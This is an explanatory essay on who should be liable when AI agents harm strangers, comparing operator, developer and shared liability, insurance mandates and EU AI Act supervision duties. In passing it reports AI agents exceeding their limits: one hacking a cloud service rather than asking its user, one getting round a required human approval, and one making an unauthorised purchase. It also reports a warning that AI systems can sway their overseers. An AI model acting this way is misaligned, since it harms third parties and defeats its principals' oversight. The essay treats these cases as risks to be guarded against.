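- Above 89%, the engineer follows the AI without checking.

These choices are also best for everyone taken together, because the engineer bears all the costs of a bad decision. In this sense, operator liability gives efficient incentives to supervise.

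If the developer is liable instead, the engineer can lose only their reputation. Even without the AI's advice, the expected loss is 30% of $4,000, or $1,200. This is less than the $4,000 gain, so the engineer never checks a favorable recommendation.

Engineers with more reputation at stake may check the AI even though the developer would pay for an accident. They may also use and check an AI so unreliable that a liable engineer would not use it. If checking is less effective for the effort it takes, they may avoid the AI altogether, because they know they won't check it and fear that an accident would damage their reputation.

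#### What the developer does

The developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable, but the engineer can't see whether it has. The engineer knows only how reliable the technology is in general and won't pay extra for an improvement that might not exist. The developer therefore gains nothing from improving the AI when the engineer is liable, so it doesn't invest. It does invest if it is liable itself, because each accident it prevents then saves it $20,000.

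The law can therefore encourage the engineer to check or the developer to invest, and which is better depends on how reliable the AI already is. The table applies the paper's formulas at three starting points. The net benefit is the benefit minus the harm, the lost reputation, the checks and the developer's investment.

| Starting reliability | Who is liable | What they do | Chance of harm | Net benefit |
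|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Engineer | The engineer checks | 1.5% | $1,120 |
| 50% | Developer | The developer raises reliability to 63%; nobody checks | 5.5% | $990 |
| 70% | Engineer | The engineer checks | 0.9% | $1,740 |
| 70% | Developer | The developer raises reliability to 80%; nobody checks | 2.9% | $1,780 |
| 90% | Engineer | Nobody checks or invests | 1.5% | $2,360 |
| 90% | Developer | The developer raises reliability to 98%; nobody checks | 0.3% | $2,600 |

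At 90% reliability the engineer wouldn't check under either rule, so making the engineer liable loses the developer's investment without adding any checking. De Chiara and colleagues therefore conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads the operator to supervise. Even then, developer liability may be better. In this example it becomes the better rule at a reliability of about 65%, well below the level at which the engineer stops checking.

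The rule with the highest total benefit can allow more harm than another rule. At 70%, developer liability has a slightly higher net benefit than engineer liability, but harm is about three times as likely. The checks cost money and lead the engineer to give up some new designs that would have been fine. A legislator who cared more about injuries than about total benefit might keep the engineer liable.

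Better technology can also bring more accidents. When reliability passes 89% and a liable engineer stops checking, the chance of harm jumps fivefold, because the checks had been catching four out of five hallucinations. The engineer's decision is still efficient in the model, but it leaves other people at greater risk of being hurt by a collapsed roof.

#### If checking moves the liability

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that works like a compliance defense. The engineer is liable unless the engineer checked the AI, in which case the developer pays. This rule leads to more checking than is worthwhile, and some engineers would check only to escape liability and then ignore what they found. To prevent that, a court would have to know what the check found as well as whether it took place.

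The rule weakens the case for ordinary operator liability, because in some situations it produces both checks and investment. But it produces neither when the AI is very reliable. The engineer then finds it cheaper to skip the check and accept the small risk, so the developer isn't liable and has no reason to invest.

### If buyers could see how reliable the AI is

An older model is more favorable to making users liable. According to De Chiara and colleagues, Hay and Spier (2005) studied products whose users injure other people and found that making only the users liable leads to the best result, provided that users can pay and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety.

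De Chiara and colleagues get the same result in their own model when they assume the engineer can see how reliable the AI is. The engineer will pay more for a safer AI because it reduces the damages the engineer expects to owe. The developer can then recover the cost of its improvements through the price, although it owes nothing for accidents. The main disagreement about operator liability is therefore over how much buyers can find out about an AI's reliability.

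Deployers of AI agents probably differ in how well they can compare suppliers. A bank that runs thousands of trials before it signs a contract can do this fairly well. The property company may have only a general test score, which doesn't measure how often an AI agent closes the wrong repair report. Developers also keep their training data and designs secret. Operator liability is therefore more likely to improve the products that large, expert customers buy, though small customers benefit if they get the same version.

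Users may also be unable to pay. Hay and Spier found that it can then be desirable to make the manufacturer liable for whatever the user can't cover.

### From advice to action

Both models need some care when applied to AI agents, because the engineer always makes the final decision, whereas an AI agent may have closed the report, sent the email or deleted the file before anyone looks at it. A later check can limit the damage only if there is still time. If the property company reads the closed reports every evening, it may catch a slow leak in time, but not a burst pipe. A deployer could make its AI agent more like the engineer's adviser by requiring approval for risky actions, though this would cause some delay.

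De Chiara and colleagues also assume that a check is equally effective no matter how rarely it finds a mistake. But a person who has read 5,000 correct closures in a row may not read the next one very closely. Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian even though it had a backup driver. If attention fades as AI agents improve, liability may make deployers keep a human supervisor but not ensure that the supervisor stays alert.

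The model also leaves out contracts that shift liability after an accident. Under developer liability, the large suppliers could try to recover their losses from customers who had agreed to indemnify them, which would remove some of the incentive to invest. In the model, everyone can pay in full, but small deployers and small suppliers often can't.

### Whom legal scholars would hold liable

Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) would hold deployers liable for wrongs that autonomous machines commit in the course of their deployment. The law would treat the machine as an agent without making it a legal person. Huberman is writing about physical machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, but the same reasoning could cover the flood. The property company would pay if it would have been careless for a clerk to close the report, as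 under Schneier's proposal.

Huberman's reason is corrective justice, the idea that whoever is responsible for a wrong should repair the victim's loss. Negligence law may leave victims uncompensated when a machine behaves in ways nobody could foresee. Huberman also rejects the strict liability that applies to explosives and wild animals, because autonomous machines may be safer than the people they replace. The corrective justice argument does not depend on the incentive premises, so Huberman could still say that the right party had paid even if liability did not make deployers supervise better.

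Herbosch starts from incentives and puts the stricter rule on developers. They would be strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault, except where a deployer made an informed choice to take the risk or where the technology brings large benefits to outsiders. In the second case, Herbosch would spread some of the cost across society through insurance or subsidies. Deployers would be liable only for carelessness, but those who knew more would have to take more care. A doctor who had read clear warnings about the faults of a simple tool for classifying scans would face something close to strict liability. The driver of a semi-autonomous car would have a lighter duty, because nobody can grasp everything that might go wrong with it.

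This gives developers a reason to explain their products, since a well-informed customer carries more of the liability. But it could also encourage them to warn about everything. Herbosch recognizes the related danger that developers might design products to highlight the deployer's negligence instead of reducing harm. Deployers might prefer not to ask for test results. Herbosch's standard takes account of a deployer's experience and expertise, so a bank would find it harder to plead ignorance than a small landlord would.

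Dividing liability between the two firms doesn't avoid the trade-off De Chiara and colleagues describe. The larger the deployer's share, the more it will supervise and the less the developer will invest.

Kolt would decide who is liable by looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. That could make the developer liable for a fault in the model and the deployer liable for giving the agent reckless permissions. Kolt also suggests adapting the rule on careless hiring and supervision to cover those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

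Another rule that Kolt considers could backfire. Agency law holds specialists to a higher standard of skill, so a court might expect more from an AI agent built for one field than from a general-purpose one. Large developers could respond by leaving specialized products to smaller companies with less money for testing. The property company would then be buying its repair software from a supplier that couldn't pay for flood damage.

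### Incentives for the AI agents themselves

Arbel and colleagues think making people liable is necessary but won't be enough. They ask readers to imagine that the law could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. The company usually can't foresee such a crime or watch every employee constantly, while the employee can prevent it by not committing it. Similarly, they argue, a deployer can't review every decision an AI agent makes without losing the benefit of using the agent.

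Their solution is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. Each action would need a secure digital certificate linking it to the company and its owners. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those managing an A-corp would try to avoid damages that used up its resources, and would supervise the AI systems below them for the same reason. A-corps that supervised badly would run out of money and disappear.

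This would let the law provide the missing wages and assets. AI systems would have to pursue goals consistently enough to respond to losses, but they wouldn't have to be conscious. Kolt, however, quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI program that cares about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Agency law exists largely to deal with such conflicts. Arbel and colleagues believe that AI agents already pursue goals that differ from their users' goals. If so, the conflict exists with or without A-corps.

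Losing money also does little to prevent honest mistakes. An A-corp might pay for better tests after a flood, but the threat of damages would not by itself help an AI agent recognize a leak. And the owners could give their A-corp so little money that it would be as judgment-proof as the waste hauler. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so liability would still depend largely on how courts judged human supervision.

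### Buying the result instead of the AI agent

Kolt also quotes Oliver's warning that if agency law were applied to AI and liability depended on control, operators could "avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Huberman's rule largely avoids this problem, because liability depends on whether the machine was doing the deployer's work. Current law mostly avoids it too, because a tool can't be an independent contractor.

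A company that sells a service can be an independent contractor, however. Suppose the property company stops running its own AI agent and pays an outside firm to handle its repair requests. The outside firm runs the agent, and the property company says it bought a result and controlled nothing. Suppose also that the law makes whoever runs the agent pay for flood damage, and that the outside firm has assets of $300,000.

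| Each year | The property company runs the AI agent and checks it | An outside firm runs it and nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks | $4,000 | $0 |
| Damages the firms expect to pay | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Total cost to the firms | $14,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected damage that nobody pays for | $0 | $14,000 |

The arrangement saves the two firms $8,000 a year and doubles the expected damage to the shop. The outside firm won't pay for the checks either, because they would reduce its own expected damages by only $3,000.

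Deployers could take this only so far. The property company probably wants to choose the plumbers and approve large bills, and a court could treat this as control. Courts also look past the labels in a contract, as they did with Dish. If the company never asked how the outside firm tested its AI agent, the shop owner could sue for careless selection, as Montgomery sued the freight broker.

The large suppliers' standard terms are another obstacle, since they require customers to set limits on AI agents and review what the agents do. A deployer that buys directly from one of these suppliers can't easily claim that it had no control. It would need to buy through another firm that takes on those duties.

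Such a firm could be a better supervisor than the property company. It could train one team to read closed reports for hundreds of landlords, and it would notice when the same fault appeared in several buildings. Whether it would check the reports depends on how much it has to lose. In this example, checking would be worth the cost to the outside firm if it had more than $400,000 in assets.

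## Ways to write a deployer liability rule

Whether a firm checks its AI agent's work depends on how much the firm has to lose, which lawmakers can change through the liability rule they write. The table compares six rules for harm that an AI agent does to a stranger.

| Rule | What the injured person must prove | How a deployer might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict on-behalf-of liability | That the AI agent caused the harm while doing the deployer's work | Pay an outside firm with few assets to run the AI agent, or delete the logs |
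| Liability only for negligent supervision | That the deployer supervised carelessly and so caused the harm | Keep too few records for anyone to prove carelessness |
| Strict liability with a compliance defense | The same as under strict liability; the deployer must then prove that its procedures were reasonable | Adopt procedures that impress a court but prevent little |
| Strict liability with higher damages for deployers that did not supervise | The same as under strict liability, plus a lack of supervision to get the higher amount | Produce paperwork, or own too little to pay |
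| Liability shared with the developer | That the AI agent caused the harm, and which firms built and deployed it | Push its share onto a weaker firm by contract |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance or minimum capital | The same as under strict liability | Operate without cover, or find an insurer that never asks about supervision |

The next table shows how much the property company would save each year by having someone read the closed repair reports. As before, these checks cost $4,000 and cut the chance of a $1,000,000 flood from 2% to 1%. Every flood leads to a successful claim, and the small company has no insurance unless the law requires it.

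| Rule | Saving for a company that can pay in full | Saving for a company with $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Negligent supervision | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Strict liability with a complete compliance defense | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Triple damages for deployers that did not supervise | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Half the liability, with the developer owing the rest | $5,000 | $2,000 |
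| Compulsory full insurance, priced to reflect the checks | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Any of these rules would lead the large company to check. Checking clearly benefits the small one only if it has to buy insurance. Triple damages don't increase its incentive, because it can't pay even ordinary damages.

### Should the injured person have to prove carelessness?

A working group of Singapore lawyers tested both answers on an invented case in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Alice uses an AI agent as a personal assistant and tells it to ask her before doing anything with serious consequences. The agent has to book a popular class at midnight, but the cloud service that stores her card details is down. It knows it should ask Alice, reasons that she is asleep, and hacks the service. Other customers' documents leak,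 and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

The group thought that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims might get nothing under a negligence rule. Even if someone had been careless, the victims would struggle to prove who, which strict liability would not require them to do.

If the law treated an AI agent as an employee, the deployer would have to pay for the AI agent's share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, explains that an employer owes the employee's entire share on top of its own. If a jury put 60% of the fault for the flood on the AI agent, 10% on the property company and 30% on the supplier, the property company would owe 70%.

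Some members of the Singapore group objected that strict liability treats firms that invested in testing and safeguards the same as firms that didn't. Others replied that a careful firm still chose to use a technology it knew to be unpredictable. The objection is true of any one accident, but a careful firm has fewer accidents and so pays less in damages over time.

A different objection, from *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld 2026), is that even if strict liability makes people safer, it could raise their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. This is a bigger concern when the people at risk are the deployer's own customers, who pay for its insurance through higher prices, than when they are outsiders like the owner of the flooded shop, who buys nothing from the property company.

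A negligence rule also has a drawback for careful firms. Courts often judge care by industry custom, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, links this practice to an "anti-innovation bias". A deployer that replaced its human reviewers with a better automated check might look careless because no other firm had done it.

The two rules can also be combined. *Acting with AI* (2026) would base liability on how a person and an AI system divided the planning, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when there is no evidence of that division. Suppose a deployer were strictly liable if it had no logs, and liable only for negligence if it kept them. If the property company deleted its logs, a claimant would have only a 30% chance of tracing a flood, and the company could expect to pay $6,000 a year. Keeping the logs and checking the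 reports would cost it only $4,000 a year. By contrast, deleting the logs was the cheapest choice under ordinary strict liability. The shop owner would still bear the loss from floods that careful checks had missed.

### Rewarding supervision, and paying for paperwork

In the waste example, monitoring the hauler raises the chemical company's expected liability from $15,000 to $18,000 a year and costs another $20,000. If courts triple damages only for companies that did not monitor, the company expects to pay $45,000 without monitoring and $38,000 with it, so monitoring is cheaper.

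Now suppose the company spends $2,000 on a manual and some training certificates and never looks at a truck. If courts mistake this for monitoring, they won't triple the damages, and the company's total cost is only $17,000, though the river is no safer than before. With these numbers, paperwork is cheaper than monitoring if courts accept it more than 30% of the time.

Courts can also err by tripling damages against companies that did monitor. If they do this in more than about 19% of such cases, a company does better to skip monitoring and pay the higher amount. Lawmakers can discourage sham supervision by requiring the deployer to prove that it supervised, but if courts test that proof strictly, they will also penalize some companies that did supervise.

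A complete compliance defense makes paperwork even more valuable, as experience with harassment procedures suggests. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) describes a version in which companies get immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and public disclosure. With immunity, a company would no longer fear that its own records could be used to sue it, and an outside auditor is harder to fool than a court reading a manual.

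But good safeguards can fail. Haykel recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases. Immunity would leave the victims of such failures without compensation unless it came from another source. Haykel discusses no-fault compensation as a separate approach and suggests looking for ways to combine it with the others.

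### Dividing the cost with the developer

Sharing liability weakens both firms' incentives. The supplier with 1,000 customers could halve the chance of a flood by spending $2,000,000 a year on testing. If its customers already check their reports, testing prevents another $5,000,000 of expected damage, so the supplier will test only if it bears at least 40% of each loss. If the supplier already tests, each customer's $4,000 of checks prevents $5,000 of expected damage, so the customer will check only if it bears at least 80%. Those shares add up to 120%, so no division of a single award leads to both precautions, although both are worth their cost.

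One solution makes the supplier pay the whole loss unless the property company failed to check, in which case the property company pays it all. Each firm then has enough reason to do its part. But this again depends on courts being able to tell whether a check was real.

Victims need a simple way to collect from a group of firms. The Singapore group considered letting them sue any firm in a defined set, and that firm could then recover contributions from the others. Because disputes over contributions could take years, the law could name one firm to pay first, based on its wealth or its closeness to the harm. IMDA also notes that firms with more bargaining power could still shift the cost through their terms of use. Large suppliers already require indemnities from customers, and these would shift the cost unless the law limited them.

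Some proposals leave deployers out. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make only the developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable, and only for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. That focus is sensible if the danger lies in the model itself, but the bill would not cover a flooded shop or an unlawful sales call, where the permissions and instructions the deployer gave may matter more.

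### Compulsory insurance or minimum capital

Trout argues that firms that can't pay for the harm they do won't insure against it unless the law makes them. He cites research on environmental liability that found insurance requirements can improve outcomes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares compulsory AI insurance for developers or deployers to motor insurance, which guarantees accident victims some compensation.

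Providers of AI legal services, for example, might need such a requirement. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* points out that many of them are young companies with little money, and that they often limit their liability by contract.

Lawmakers could instead require a deployer to hold a minimum amount of capital. In the flood example, $400,000 is about enough to make checking worthwhile, though it would leave the shop owner with most of the loss. Compulsory insurance can cover the full $1,000,000 without making a small company set aside that much money. According to Trout, theory doesn't settle which requirement is better, because that depends on whether the firm has more control over the chance of an accident or over its size. Reading closed reports mostly affects the chance of a flood, while a cap on what an AI agent can spend limits the size of a loss.

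A requirement to insure fails if insurers won't sell the cover. According to CSIS, nearly all major oil ports require cover, so when tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to insurance, they couldn't unload and Iran's exports plummeted. Many insurers now exclude AI, so a broad requirement could stop small businesses from using AI agents. Lawmakers could start with the uses that insurers already cover, or let deployers in one industry insure each other, as shipowners do.

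Someone also has to find deployers that don't buy insurance. A police officer can look up a car's license plate, but an AI agent may carry nothing that identifies its owner. Arbel and colleagues propose a registry for their AI-run companies and doubt that enough people would join voluntarily. A similar registry could record whether each deployer is insured.

### A direct duty to supervise

A law can also order deployers to supervise and punish those that don't, even before anyone gets hurt. The EU AI Act takes this approach for "high-risk" AI systems. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer has to:

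- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months

These duties cover setting limits on a system, watching it and stopping it. They cover much less of how a deployer chooses a system, although public authorities must not use one that is missing from an EU database.

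Deployers don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to listed sensitive uses such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment didn't change the wording of Article 26.

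One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI. Deployers therefore still have little detailed guidance on how to oversee AI well.

The property company's AI agent would probably not count as high-risk, because it sorts repair requests and doesn't control anything dangerous. The company would have only a general duty to help its staff understand AI. Deployers used to have to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge, but since the July amendment they only have to take measures to help staff develop it.

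A direct duty doesn't depend on a victim who can trace the harm or a deployer that can pay for it. It also makes it harder to get rid of evidence, though six months may be too short. Krakauer sued three years after the last of the calls in his case, and logs kept for the minimum period would have disappeared by then. (Article 26 does require longer storage if the system's purpose calls for it.)

But someone has to enforce the duty, and American brokerages had very different rates of misconduct under the same supervision rule. Article 26 also doesn't compensate anyone. An injured person would have to rely on national law, where a breach might help prove that the deployer was careless. Liability can give deployers a reason to do more than the duty's minimum, while the duty requires them to keep the logs that a claimant needs.

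### What could prove supervision

Companies preparing for Article 26 often pointed to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A court would need better evidence, because a chart shows who is supposed to supervise but not whether that person ever looked at what the AI agent did or had the power to stop it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises deployers to record the limits of an AI agent's authority. The record is more useful if software enforces those limits. A member of the Singapore group described an AI agent that needed approval from the head of engineering to release its bug fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the AI agent found a way around the approval step. A court could ask whether the deployer had tested the limits before relying on them.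 Software did not enforce Alice's instruction to ask first, so the AI agent could ignore it.

Logs can show what an AI agent did, and access records can show whether a person looked at it. If staff approved 500 closed reports in ten minutes, they spent little more than a second on each, and the high review rate would be evidence of poor supervision. Hidden tests would give better evidence. The property company could add 20 invented leaks to the closed reports each month and record how many the reviewer reopened.

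The reviewer should also see the tenant's original message, not just the AI agent's summary. Gabison and Xian warn that AI systems can influence the people meant to oversee them.

A deployer's response to earlier incidents may be the most useful evidence, because it is dated and hard to fake with paperwork. A property company that reopened only one report after a leak would repeat Dish's mistake of dealing with Krakauer's complaint but not with SSN's calling list. If it stopped the AI agent from closing any report that mentioned water, it would have dealt with the cause. Courts should be careful with this evidence when the earlier problem was different, since a company can respond well to one kind of mistake and still miss another.

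### Small deployers

A fixed standard of supervision can cost a small business more than the damage it prevents. Suppose a landlord gets a twentieth as many repair reports as the property company, so the yearly chance of a flood is 0.1%. A reviewing service that halved that chance would save $500 a year in expected damage. If the cheapest service costs $4,000, the landlord shouldn't buy it, and a court shouldn't call the decision careless.

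The landlord can still use cheaper precautions, such as blocking the AI agent from closing reports about water. Strict liability lets the landlord choose which precautions to use. Insurance might also be affordable, because the expected damage is only $1,000 a year. A negligence rule or a compliance defense would work better for small deployers if it specified a few inexpensive limits that were enough for ordinary uses.

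Article 26 makes no exception for small deployers. The July amendment simplified some of the paperwork for small companies that provide high-risk AI, but a small employer that uses AI to rank job applicants will have the same basic oversight duties as a bank.

### Businesses that only benefit

Lawmakers also have to decide what "on behalf of" should cover. Suppose a tenant who likes their landlord, a property company, tells an AI agent to help it, and the agent posts hundreds of fake reviews praising the company. The company benefits, but it didn't choose the agent and had no way to limit, watch or stop it. As with the Olive Garden faxes, making the company pay would not lead to any supervision. If the company learned that the reviews were fake and still used them in its advertisements, it would be responsible for its own conduct.

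Who benefits still matters to fairness. The Singapore group suggested considering whether the firms that gain most from AI agents also bear a matching share of the risk. That is a good reason for the rule to cover a company that pays an outside firm to run an AI agent for it. The company chose the firm and can set conditions. If it were exempt, it could escape liability by outsourcing the work.

A rule that made customers liable for AI used by any firm they pay would go too far. A property company, for example, shouldn't be liable if its plumber's scheduling software sends a van to the wrong address and the driver blocks an ambulance. A narrower rule could cover work the company would otherwise do itself, such as answering tenants' repair requests. Courts already consider something similar when they ask whether a contractor's work is part of the principal's regular business.
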